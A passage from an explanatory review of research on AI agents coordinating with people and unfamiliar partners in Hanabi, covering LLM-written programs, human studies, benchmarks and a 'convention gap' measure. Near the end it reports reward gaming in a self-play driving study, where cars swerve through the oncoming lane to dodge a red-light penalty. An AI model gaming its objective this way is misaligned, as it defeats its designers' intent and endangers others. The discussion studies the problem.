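Both hybrids scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with a copy of itself. They had learned its conventions and played better than it did. High-entropy agents trained without a program to imitate scored only 4.41 with the same bot, so the extra term determines which conventions the network learns.

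The hybrids also scored 3 or 4 points higher with the AH2AC2 bots than the programs they imitated did. The guide had helped those programs little with these bots, so much of the improvement probably comes from the skill the network acquired in self-play.

More self-play didn't always make an agent a better partner. In five-player games, the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra averaged 23.16 with copies of itself, compared with 21.75 for the programs alone. With the Will-Hanabi bot, the hybrid averaged 20.03, while the programs averaged 20.91. Self-play may have made the network deviate slightly from the written conventions in larger teams.

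Chirra and colleagues tested the models only with bots, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective real-world coordination with humans. The Will-Hanabi bot is an especially favourable partner for this method because it consistently follows the same rules the models received.

### What the models already knew

Unlike agents that start from random play, a language model may have read the H-Group's website during its original training. To find out how much the models knew, Chirra and colleagues asked them 12 questions about the Level 1 conventions and gave them 12 worked examples to solve. Another language model marked the answers:

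| Model | Recall of conventions | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 75% |

The models could describe most of the conventions but were worse at applying them. Chirra and colleagues think having the guide and being able to test a program may help a model turn what it remembers into working code.

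Fable's score rose from 14.87 without the guide to 20.25 with it, but the instructions about its partners also changed. Without the guide, the instructions said not to assume that partners shared its conventions, whereas with the guide they said that all partners followed Level 1 of the H-Group conventions. Fable may have gained partly from reading the rules and partly from learning that its partners would use rules it already knew. A third version that named the H-Group conventions without including the guide would help separate the two effects.

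Prior knowledge may also have raised the scores without the guide. One of Fable's programs from that condition predicts which card its partner will discard next, and the code calls that card the "chop".

Chirra and colleagues' best evidence against memorization comes from another game, Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the game's six standard kitchens, yet its programs coordinated better in them than agents from earlier methods. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell exactly how much the models' earlier training contributed. A more direct test for Hanabi would use newly invented conventions, which a model could learn only from the text it received.

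## Do agents that coordinate with each other also coordinate with people?

Chirra and colleagues could test their programs in thousands of games because every partner was also a program. People play slowly and usually expect payment, so most papers on zero-shot coordination report cross-play between separate training runs instead of games with people. Hu and colleagues, in their other-play paper, called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human players.

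### Twenty players from a board-game club

Hu and colleagues ran an initial test with 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, without knowing how either had learned or what strategy it used. The other-play bot had also trained on the auxiliary task of predicting whether cards were playable. The self-play bot was one of the SAD agents that Hu and Foerster had released. The researchers picked both bots by their cross-play scores.

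Luck strongly affects scores in Hanabi, and some decks make a perfect score impossible. To limit the effect of luck, the researchers used each deck twice, once with each bot and with a different person each time. They also alternated which bot people played with first, so that practice wouldn't favour either one.

| | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 9.15 ± 1.18 |
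| Games ending in a third failed play | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The bots tied on the other two decks. If they were equally good, a result this favourable to other-play would occur about four times in a thousand ($p=0.004$).

The averages use partial scoring. Strict scoring, which gives zero to any game that ends on a third failed play, would have lowered both bots' averages. Only three of the 20 games with the self-play bot avoided a third failed play, so its strict average could not have exceeded 3.75, even if all three had been perfect. The other-play bot avoided a third failed play in 11 games, so its strict average could not have exceeded 13.75.

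The method with the higher cross-play score also did better with people, which gives some support to cross-play as a test. But the self-play bot also had a fairly high cross-play score. It averaged 23.99 with its own copy and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds. With people, its average was almost 12 points below that cross-play score. Other-play agents of the same kind as the other bot averaged 22.07 with one another, only about one point more than the self-play agents, but the difference between the two bots with people was 6.6 points.

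The 20.99 may be misleading partly because it came from partners with the same network design. With mixed designs, SAD agents with the auxiliary task averaged only 17.65 with one another. That score would have been a better warning, but it is still far above 9.15.

### Similar scores, different preferences

With people, the other-play bot did about as well as some much weaker programs. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for the two-player game, including these:

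| Agent | Type | With its own copy | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI | Hand-written | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| Implicature AI | Hand-written | 18.9 | About 15 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | Learned | 24.0 | 9.2 |
| Other-play | Learned | 24.1 | 15.8 |

The two hand-written programs apply the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being relevant and saying as much as the listener needs. Hundreds of people took part in the experiments with them. All copies of a hand-written program are identical, so its self-play score is also its score with other copies. On that measure, Intentional AI scored more than 11 points lower than other-play, but with people their scores differed by less than one point.

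The studies used different players and conditions, so small differences in the last column mean little. For rough comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for human pairs on hanab.live.

Siu and colleagues then compared a learned partner with a hand-written one. The learned partner was the same kind of other-play agent that the club members had played with, and the hand-written one was SmartBot, the rule-based program with the best self-play score. They expected the other-play agent to score higher and be the more popular partner because it is trained to play with strangers, which SmartBot was not designed to do.

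Twenty-nine adults, most of whom considered themselves experienced at Hanabi, played a practice game and then three games with each agent. They didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. After each game, participants rated 12 statements about the team, the agent and their own play. At the end, they compared the two agents on eight questions, such as which they trusted more and which they understood better.

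The scores did not differ significantly between the agents ($p=0.71$). With 29 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it didn't find the advantage the researchers had expected. In their ratings, however, participants preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork, and had a generally negative view of the other-play agent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports that the other-play agent's moves left players frustrated and confused.

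Participants' agreement that the team was playing well correlated only weakly with the score. The correlation was about 0.28, so the score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in their answers. Ratings of how well the agent itself was playing had no significant correlation with the score, so a participant could do reasonably well with an agent and still think poorly of it.

Scores also rose from the first set of three games to the second ($p=0.009$), which the researchers attribute to people adapting their play. Someone who plays a single game with a stranger, as in the board-game club, has no time to adapt in this way.

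*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger experiment, in which 241 people played with eight agents, including other-play and levels 1, 2 and 4 of off-belief learning. The researchers first measured the agents without human players, using game scores and measures from information theory and game theory, and then tested which measurements correlated with people's preferences. Self-play and cross-play scores were only weak to moderate predictors. Eight agents are too few to estimate such a relationship precisely, but a researcher who chose among them by cross-play score would often have missed the one that people liked best.

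### Rating a partner

*More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers need criteria besides task performance to build AI teammates rather than tools, and tried out such criteria in a pilot study with Hanabi. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to 94 students and used it to validate two questionnaires. One measures how cooperative the partner seemed to participants. The other measures their sense of being a team, with separate questions about the partner's contribution and their own.

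Each student played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program called Piers and two with a learning agent called Rainbow. They answered on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Average rating | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

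The students rated Piers almost as highly as a human partner. The difference in cooperativity was small, and the difference in the overall sense of being a team could easily have been due to chance. Rainbow scored far lower on both, even though its overall team rating was raised by students rating their own contribution highly whoever their partner was.

After the games, but before filling in the questionnaires, the students found out whether a partner was human. Their attitudes towards machines could therefore have affected the comparison with human partners, but wouldn't explain the large gap between the two programs.

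Rainbow had learned by playing with Piers, not with copies of itself, so this wasn't a test of self-play, and its low ratings can't come from a private code developed between copies. But an agent that learns with a single partner can still fit that partner too closely. Attig and colleagues note that Rainbow agents trained this way do well with their training partner but make more mistakes with others. Although human play inspired the rules Piers follows, training with Piers didn't make Rainbow a good partner for people.

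The question that comes closest to asking about a clash of conventions was whether the partner seemed able to notice that the two players were approaching the goal in different ways. The researchers dropped it because students were less confident about their answers to it than to any other question on the cooperativity scale, and because those answers fitted poorly with the rest. Players may find a partner unhelpful without being able to tell that it follows a different convention.

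Attig and colleagues report ratings but not game scores, and leave the link between the two to future work. The students may have disliked Rainbow partly because they lost more games with it. This doesn't explain the 2021 experiment, in which people scored about the same with both agents but still preferred SmartBot.

### The AH2AC2 leaderboard

In the AH2AC2 challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues use their human proxies to compare agents under the same conditions.

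A research team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key that allows one evaluation run. Its agent then plays 1,000 games with the two-player proxies and 1,000 with the three-player proxies over the internet. The games cover every seating arrangement, and in some three-player games the agent fills two seats. The server shows the agent only what a player in that seat would see. The proxies are kept private so that nobody can train an agent to exploit them. Scoring is strict, and the leaderboard shows both the mean and the median score.

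These were the first results, apart from DeepSeek-R1's:

| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | n/a | n/a |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| HDR-IPPO | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
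| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Best response to a clone, all human games* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |
| *Human proxies with each other* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

The agents in the last two rows are reference points. They trained on the full private collection of human games, while the other agents trained on human data had only 1,000 games for each team size.

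Off-belief learning came first in the two-player game without using any human games. Its average score was less than two points below the proxies' average with each other. This is good evidence that a method without human data can produce a partner that works with human-like play, at least of the kind these proxies represent.

The other-play agent was less consistent. Half its two-player games scored 19 or more, but the mean was only 13.91, so the other half must have averaged less than 9. Many of those games probably ended in a third failed play, which gave a score of zero to partners who otherwise understood each other well enough to score in the high teens.

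The table is fairer to some methods than to others. The off-belief agent came from Hu and colleagues' original release. Dizdarević and colleagues trained the other-play agent themselves, using a network without memory, so it differed from the agents that the club members and the participants in the 2021 experiment played with. They trained only one independent PPO agent and one Fictitious Co-Play agent, and scores from a single run can be misleadingly high or low.

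In an optional second test, agents predict moves from human games. The score is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent gives to the move the person made, so lower is better. The off-belief learning agent scored 1.33, a typical probability of about 26%, and the other-play agent scored 7.81, or about 0.04%. The test heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, and an agent that always picks the same one of two good hints will often be wrong about people who use both. Even so, the off-belief agent evidently gives most human moves a reasonable probability, whereas the other-play agent gives many of them almost none.

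### High cross-play, low scores with human-trained bots

None of the leaderboard's agents used the high entropy bonus that has given the best cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues filled this gap in November 2026. Besides their own programs, they tested four agents from each of four methods that use neither human games nor written conventions. Each agent played with the AH2AC2 bots and with the rule-following Will-Hanabi bot. The scores use strict scoring, with standard errors for the games with bots:

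| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 ± 1.54 | 3.96 ± 0.48 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 ± 0.09 | 4.41 ± 0.08 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 ± 0.16 | 5.19 ± 0.04 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6, PPO version | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 ± 0.15 | 5.56 ± 0.13 |

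The high entropy bonus raised the cross-play score by almost 9 points, but the agents did no better with the human-trained bots. Their average score with those bots was 2 points lower than that of ordinary PPO agents, though the difference could be due to chance because the ordinary agents' scores varied so much.

The ordinary PPO agents typically scored about 3 points above or below their average with the AH2AC2 bots (the standard error was 1.54 across four agents), so some runs apparently settled on conventions closer to the bots' than others did. The high-entropy agents, whose training gave them a reason to agree with each other but not with people, all scored nearly the same with the bots, and nearly the same with each other as with their own copies. This suggests that they had learned almost the same conventions in every run, and that people use different ones.

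Among the three methods with cross-play scores above 23, the ranking reverses when the partners are human-trained bots. The high-entropy agents have the highest cross-play score but the lowest score with the bots, where the level 4 agents do best by a wide margin. Choosing the high-entropy agents over the level 4 agents would gain 0.67 points with other AI agents and lose about 8 with the bots. Three methods are too few to establish that better cross-play generally makes an agent a worse partner for people.

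The two off-belief agents are particularly hard to compare. Level 6 draws more inferences from its partner's choices than level 4, and people may not make those extra inferences. But different research teams also trained the two agents with different learning algorithms. Finding out whether the extra levels hurt coordination would require testing levels 1 to 6 from the same training run with the same bots.

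All four methods averaged less than 6 points with the Will-Hanabi bot. Level 4 scored 19.70 with the AH2AC2 bots but 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both substitute for H-Group players. One likely reason is that the Will-Hanabi bot applies its rules to every hint, even if its partner doesn't use them. If an off-belief agent gives a hint for its literal content, the bot may treat it as an instruction to play a card. The AH2AC2 bots learned from more varied play, so they may work better with partners that don't follow those rules.

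Chirra and colleagues conclude that high cross-play between runs is necessary but not sufficient for coordination with unfamiliar partners, and point out that cross-play remains the main measure in the field. However, the spread among the ordinary PPO agents suggests that a training method with low cross-play can still occasionally produce an agent that suits people well, though it can't be relied on to do so every time.

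### Why scores from the two tests don't mix

The leaderboard and the 2026 retest both report scores with AH2AC2 bots, but the scores differ for methods that appear in both. Level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 21.04 on the leaderboard and 19.70 in the retest, while independent PPO averaged 10.16 on the leaderboard and 13.60 in the retest.

The difference for PPO is unsurprising because the two tests used different agents. But the level 4 agents came from the same public release in both tests, and a gap of 1.34 points over so many games is too large to be chance in the deals, so something about the evaluation must have differed. The bots' scores with each other also differed, at 22.76 on the leaderboard and 23.80 in the retest.

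Comparing scores from different tests can change a ranking. Chirra and colleagues' hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 20.98 with the bots, so off-belief learning seems slightly better if we use its leaderboard score of 21.04. But in the retest, where both played under the same conditions, off-belief learning scored more than a point lower than the hybrid. Both tests put off-belief learning well ahead of independent PPO, and rankings within each table are more reliable than comparisons between the tables.

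### What human proxies can stand for

The AH2AC2 proxies learned only from H-Group players, whose two-player games average 23.09 points. That is about 6 points above the average of 17 reported for pairs on hanab.live in 2021, and 7 above the average for the Board Game Arena games used to build the piKL3 agents. An agent's score with the proxies can therefore at best predict how it would do with practised H-Group players. It is little evidence of how the agent would do with beginners or members of a board-game club. In the piKL3 experiment, human experts did far better with other experts than with beginners, so the choice of partner can matter a great deal.

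H-Group players also differ in style, but the proxies may not capture much of that variety. There are only two proxies for each team size, and Dizdarević and colleagues found that they scored consistently in every pairing, which suggested that they had converged on compatible strategies. Two agents this compatible can't represent all the disagreements between real players.

People also change as they play. The participants in the 2021 experiment scored higher in their second set of games than in their first. A proxy can react to its partner's earlier moves within a game, but it doesn't carry anything over to the next one. Testing an agent with a proxy would therefore miss the benefit of hints that seem odd at first but are easy to learn. For example, people scored far better with one of Hu and Sadigh's instructed agents after reading its instruction.

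It is hard to say whether proxies make an agent look better or worse than people would. Extra training removed almost all the proxies' lost games, but real players still blunder, so a proxy would be the easier partner in that respect. But a person who notices that a stranger's hints don't follow the H-Group's rules can stop looking for extra meaning in them. The proxies had no examples of this to learn from.

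Some results with the AH2AC2 proxies agree with those from other substitutes for human players. Off-belief learning clearly beat other-play both with these proxies and with Clone Bot, which learned from players on a different website. But tests with proxies can only measure an agent's score, not whether people find it frustrating to play with. In experiments with people, two agents with similar scores could differ greatly in how much people wanted to play with them.

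Only games with people can settle these questions. Dizdarević and colleagues hadn't yet run any, but they proposed comparing how well people play with the human-trained proxies and with other people. In the 2026 retest, off-belief agents at level 4 scored about 8 points more with the proxies than high-entropy agents did, and it would also be useful to test whether the same gap appears with people. The board-game club experiment detected a difference of 6.6 points with only 20 players, so a study not much larger, with H-Group members, might be enough.

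## How do human conventions differ from those agents learn?

An agent's low score with people shows that the partners misunderstood each other, but not which signals caused the misunderstanding. One way to find out is to study the signals people use. *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2023) is a qualitative study of conventions that players follow without stating them. Fukushima and colleagues list several candidate conventions that overlap with these hidden rules: playing the newest card, hinting only at cards the team will eventually play, and drawing conclusions from the timing of a hint.

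In September 2026, Fukushima and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much such rules contribute and whether agents follow the same ones, neither of which a catalogue can show.

### The convention gap

Whenever someone plays a card, grounded information gives an exact probability that the play will fail. The convention gap compares these probabilities with what happened. Over $N$ plays,

$$\text{convention gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

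where $\hat p_i$ is the literal failure probability of play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. If a set of plays has an average literal failure probability of 40% and only 10% fail, the gap is 30 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues work through an example. A player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. That leaves these copies unaccounted for:

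| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only three of the eight remaining copies are playable (the red 2 and the two blue 4s), so the literal failure probability is 5/8.

The player's other cards don't matter in this example because no hint has given information about them, but usually they matter. If hints had shown that a neighbouring card was the last unseen red 2, this card couldn't be a red 2. The full calculation therefore counts every way of filling the whole hand that is consistent with the hints.

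### When the gap should be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their visible results, such as which cards a hint touches.
- The player uses only the record of the game, with no help from chat or an earlier look at the deck.

To see why, let $Z$ be an order of the deck that fits everything the player has seen, $\mathcal{H}$ the record of the game, and $c_s$ the partner's choice at turn $s$. Then

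$$P(Z\mid\mathcal{H})\propto P(Z)\prod_s P(c_s\mid Z,\mathcal{H}_s),$$

where $\mathcal{H}_s$ is the record up to that turn. A fair shuffle makes $P(Z)$ the same for every order. The condition on the partner makes the product the same for every order that fits the record. All those orders are then equally likely, which is exactly what the literal calculation assumes. The player's own moves add nothing, because they depend only on the record.

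A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the condition. In simulations with partners that met it, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over about two million plays.

If the shuffle is fair and nobody has outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices carried information beyond the literal hints, but it doesn't prove that the players shared a convention. In the earlier example, Alice names green with probability 0.4 when Bob's green card is playable and 0.1 when it isn't. If Bob plays every green card she points out without considering why she did so, the expected failure rate from literal information is 70%, but the actual rate is about 37%. The gap is 33 points, even though the two have agreed on nothing and Bob has inferred nothing. Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of up to 15.5 points in simulations of this kind,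 with partners that hinted at playable cards.

A gap of zero is just as easy to misread. An agent that plays only cards it is certain about always has a gap of zero, no matter how informative its partner is. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out.

### Human pairs and pairs of agents

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for 425 two-player games from hanab.live, after removing games and players that looked automated. They compared these with games between people and AI partners, simulated games among seven rule-based agents, and games played by the released off-belief agents with their own copies:

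| Players | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
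| Off-belief level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Human pairs made plays that looked quite dangerous but rarely failed. Most of the gap between their expected and actual failure rates came from cards that a single hint had touched, which made up 65% of their plays. Based on literal information alone, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.5% did.

About 5.3% of people's plays failed, but 15.6% would have failed if they had always chosen the card with the lowest literal failure probability. People were more likely to play a card their partner had recently hinted at, even after accounting for its literal risk.

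The result for rule-based pairs is weak evidence about AI in general. Nearly 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, so those plays added nothing to the gap. The slightly negative total comes from an agent called Flawed, which hints at random and will play a card with only a 25% chance of success. The off-belief agents show that AI pairs can have a large gap, since agents at higher levels make plays that look riskier than those of level 1 but fail less often.

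A larger gap doesn't mean a higher score. The human pairs had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged 18.52 points, compared with Level 5's 24.16. People with AI partners had a gap of 16.4 points but averaged only 7.2 under strict scoring, compared with 10.7 for the rule-based pairs.

### Equal risks with three AI partners

The games between people and AI partners come from a project that began with a 2017 experiment. In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba compared three programs called Outer, Intentional and Full.

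Outer plays cards that are certain to be playable and gives hints that add information, even if its partner can't use it yet. It might point out four red cards when none of them is playable. The hint rules out many possibilities, but a person is likely to conclude that one of the four is playable.

Intentional tries to avoid such misunderstandings by following Grice's principles of conversation. It first chooses an intended action for each of the person's cards. For every possible hint, it then predicts that the person will play any touched card that could be playable and discard any other touched card that the team might be able to spare. It rejects hints that would prompt an unwanted play or discard and scores the rest by the useful actions they should prompt, with 3 points for a play and 1 or 2 for a discard.

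Full chooses its hints the same way and also interprets the person's hints by the same rule. If a hint touches a card that might be playable, Full plays that card.

Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 of these games, played by 228 people:

| AI partner | Literal failure probability of people's plays | Actual failure rate | Gap | Cards touched by the AI's hints that were playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
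| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 57.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 59.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 43.5% |

People took about the same literal risks with all three partners, but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. They didn't know which program they were playing with. It looks as though they expected every partner's hints to have a purpose, and Outer's often had none that they could act on.

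All 22 participants who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, so the difference doesn't come from comparing different people. Two participants supplied 53% of human plays, but leaving them out reduced the difference between the two partners only from 17.9 to 17.6 points.

Full, like people, has trouble playing with Outer. In Eger and colleagues' simulations, Full averaged 17.1 points with a copy of itself but 6.9 with Outer, because it treats hints as intentional, while Outer sometimes gives them at random. As people played more games, their scores with Full rose slightly and their scores with Outer fell. Eger and colleagues suggest that people learned to expect intentional play, which made Outer even more misleading when they played with it again.

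People's expectations were least accurate for cards that no hint had touched. In human pairs, plays of these cards had a literal failure probability of 68.5%, but only 22.3% failed. With AI partners, the literal probability was 72.2% and 84.3% failed, a higher rate than if the partner's choices had carried no information. One likely reason is that a partner who hints directly at playable cards leaves mostly unplayable ones untouched.

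### Where people and off-belief agents agree

In October 2026, a follow-up study by Fukushima and Puphal, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, used the same 425 human games to compare people with off-belief agents in much more detail. They sorted plays into 21 categories by features such as the partner's last move, what hints had revealed about the card, and how long the player had waited since the last hint about it. They then calculated each group's gap in every category.

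In eleven categories, people had a larger gap than every level of agent. In the other ten, the average difference between people and agents fell from 15.9 percentage points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. People were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Some of this agreement comes from leaving out the first eleven categories, but the average difference across all 21 also fell, from 19.0 points at level 1 to 10.2 at level 2.

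The most important convention that people and level 5 agents share is to play a card immediately after a colour hint touches it. This looks reckless because a colour hint doesn't give the card's rank. When level 5 agents do it, the literal failure probability is 41.1%, but only 0.8% of the plays fail, a gap of 40.3 points. The gap is 40.9 points for people but only 1.0 for level 1 agents. This situation accounts for about three quarters of level 5's total gap.

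Without training on any human games, the agents learned to treat a colour hint as a signal to play, probably by building on level 1's tendency to hint at playable cards.

Relying on this signal hurts performance when the partner is at a lower level. When a level 1 partner gives the colour hint, 13.3% of level 5's immediate plays fail. The two agents average 19.33 points together, while level 1 averages 21.09 with a copy of itself. Level 5 seems to make the same sort of mistake with level 1 that people make with Outer.

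### Hints about a different card

People differ most from the agents in indirect reference, where a hint about one card prompts the play of another, much like a finesse. For cards played just after a colour hint touched a different card, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. For rank hints, the gaps were 41.1 and 10.3 points.

The clearest cases are 193 human plays in which no hint had ever touched the card and the partner had just given a colour hint about a different card. Based on the hints' literal information alone, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Plays after a colour hint to a different card made up 2.64% of human plays but only 0.28% of Level 5 agents' plays.

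Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint, because agents read each hint as if a fixed earlier policy had given it. The behaviour of level 1 agents makes this plausible. If a partner usually hints at playable cards, the receiver has a reason not to play a card that hasn't been hinted. When level 1 agents play their newest card without a hint, they fail 13.9 percentage points more often than literal information predicts. To use a finesse, a level 2 agent would have to treat a hint about another card as a reason to play an unhinted one, even though its model of level 1 suggests the opposite. Adding more levels doesn't obviously solve this problem.

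Training agents to copy people may not preserve indirect reference either. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human players kept the conventions people share with off-belief agents but lost the ones specific to people. Indirect reference is rare in the records, so a clone has few examples to learn from.

### What happens when agents lose a signal

A large gap shows where players depart from literal information, but not how much they would lose without a particular convention. To measure that loss, Fukushima and Puphal stopped trained level 5 agents from playing a card in certain situations and made them take their next-best action instead. Blocking any common play disrupts the game, so for comparison, other runs blocked plays at random, equally often. All runs used the same 1,000 decks.

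Blocking every immediate play after a colour hint lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents still followed the convention, since they made many of the blocked plays a turn later. The share of plays on cards hinted at earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap on those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points. When the program instead forbade playing any card that hints had identified only by colour, the agents couldn't play it later either, and the score fell by 5.77 points.

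Fukushima and Puphal then blocked narrower categories. The largest made up 12.6% of all plays and had a gap of about 57 points, yet blocking it lowered the score by only 0.39 points. Random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27, so the loss specific to the convention was about 0.12 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

When the researchers blocked each of the eight categories that contributed most to the gap separately, the losses added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points. The difference can be explained by players substituting one category of action for another. Suppose a player can act on a signal either now or next turn. Blocking only the immediate play causes a short delay, which loses perhaps 0.1 points. Blocking only the later play loses nothing, because the player has already acted. Blocking both loses the card and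 a full point, ten times the sum of the separate losses.

Some of the extra loss may come from the high rate of blocking, since random blocking might also become disproportionately harmful at rates as high as those of the joint blocks, which the researchers didn't test. The agents also had no chance to retrain, so they may have lost more than agents that could adapt. But the delayed plays show directly that agents replaced one signal with another, so a convention can carry a lot of meaning and still be easy to do without.

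The experiment can't put a price on indirect reference, because the agents use it too rarely for blocking to have any effect.

### Arbitrary but shared

Human conventions, such as playing the leftmost card in a finesse, are as arbitrary as those of self-play agents. Eger and colleagues noted that expert players often, but not universally, agree on which of several equally good cards to play first, so they designed their programs on the assumption that a person would choose arbitrarily. The conventions on hanab.live differ from those of agents because the community teaches them, whereas separate self-play runs have no common source.

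The games are consistent with this explanation. Pairs who played together only once in the sample, and whose members appeared in at most two of its games, still had a gap of 22.1 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. The sample covers only nine days, so some of the apparent strangers may have met before. People also used conventions sooner than the agents did. In the first five turns, their gap was 18.3 points, compared with 6.8 for level 5.

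Fukushima and Puphal checked their results by repeating the analysis on the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. The overall gap was 27.6 points, and the pattern across situations was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. However, those games come from the same website and community, and none scored below 13, so they confirm how H-Group players play but not how people play in general.

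Casual groups have conventions too, though probably looser ones. For example, *the depth of hanabi* describes a group at a summer maths camp, where the writer first learned the game. The group had little strategy. They played cards from left to right, took a hint to mean "play all", and already used some form of blind play like the finesse. The hanab.live games can't show whether two such groups would understand each other's blind plays.

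## Is the objective at fault, and does the same failure appear outside Hanabi?

A group of friends isn't playing Hanabi wrongly just because their hints baffle an outsider. Whether the same problem counts as a failure in a self-play agent depends on what its designer wanted the agent to do.

### Wrong goal or different test?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. A private code can look like an example. The designer wanted an agent that succeeds with others, but training rewarded success with copies of itself, and the agent earned that reward in a way that is useless to anyone else. On this reading, the objective is at fault. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, similarly blame the private conventions of self-play agents on "reward underspecification",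 meaning that there are usually many ways to maximize a given score.

On the other reading, the agent solved the task it was given. It was rewarded with the game's own score, which practised partners can legitimately raise by using a code. Bard and colleagues treated self-play as a challenge in its own right, and SAD's developers were trying to do well at it. Playing with a stranger is a different task, and an agent that fails at it has failed to generalize rather than gamed its reward.

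Simulated driving offers a clearer case of reward gaming. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) penalized cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars swerved around it through the oncoming lane and ran the light without a penalty. The designers would object to this even if every other car were a copy of the same agent, whereas a Hanabi code does no harm until the partner changes.

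Whether the objective is at fault depends on what the agents are for. A private code is good play if the goal is a strong team of copies. But self-play return is the wrong objective when the goal is a partner for people. In that case the designer made the mistake by choosing the wrong training partner, and the agent hasn't exploited a loophole in the scoring.

The objective can also be wrong in two ways. It can rank strategies in the wrong order for play with strangers, as in the lamp game, where self-play ranks a code above showing the pet. Or it can rank strategies equally and leave the choice to chance, as it does with two Hanabi codes that differ only by swapped colours. Two-player Hanabi seems closer to the second case, because Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the cross-play gap by using a larger entropy bonus, with almost no loss in self-play score. Their agents still trained only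 with copies of themselves, so training settings matter as well as the objective.

Rewarding cross-play instead wouldn't fully specify the goal either. The high-entropy agents still did poorly with bots trained on human games. A designer who wants a partner for people has to use some information about people, or hope that a general principle leads to human conventions.

### Why separate runs can meet safely in zero-sum games

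*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of the successes of self-play come from variants of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A short proof shows that with two players, the objective doesn't need to specify the opponent.

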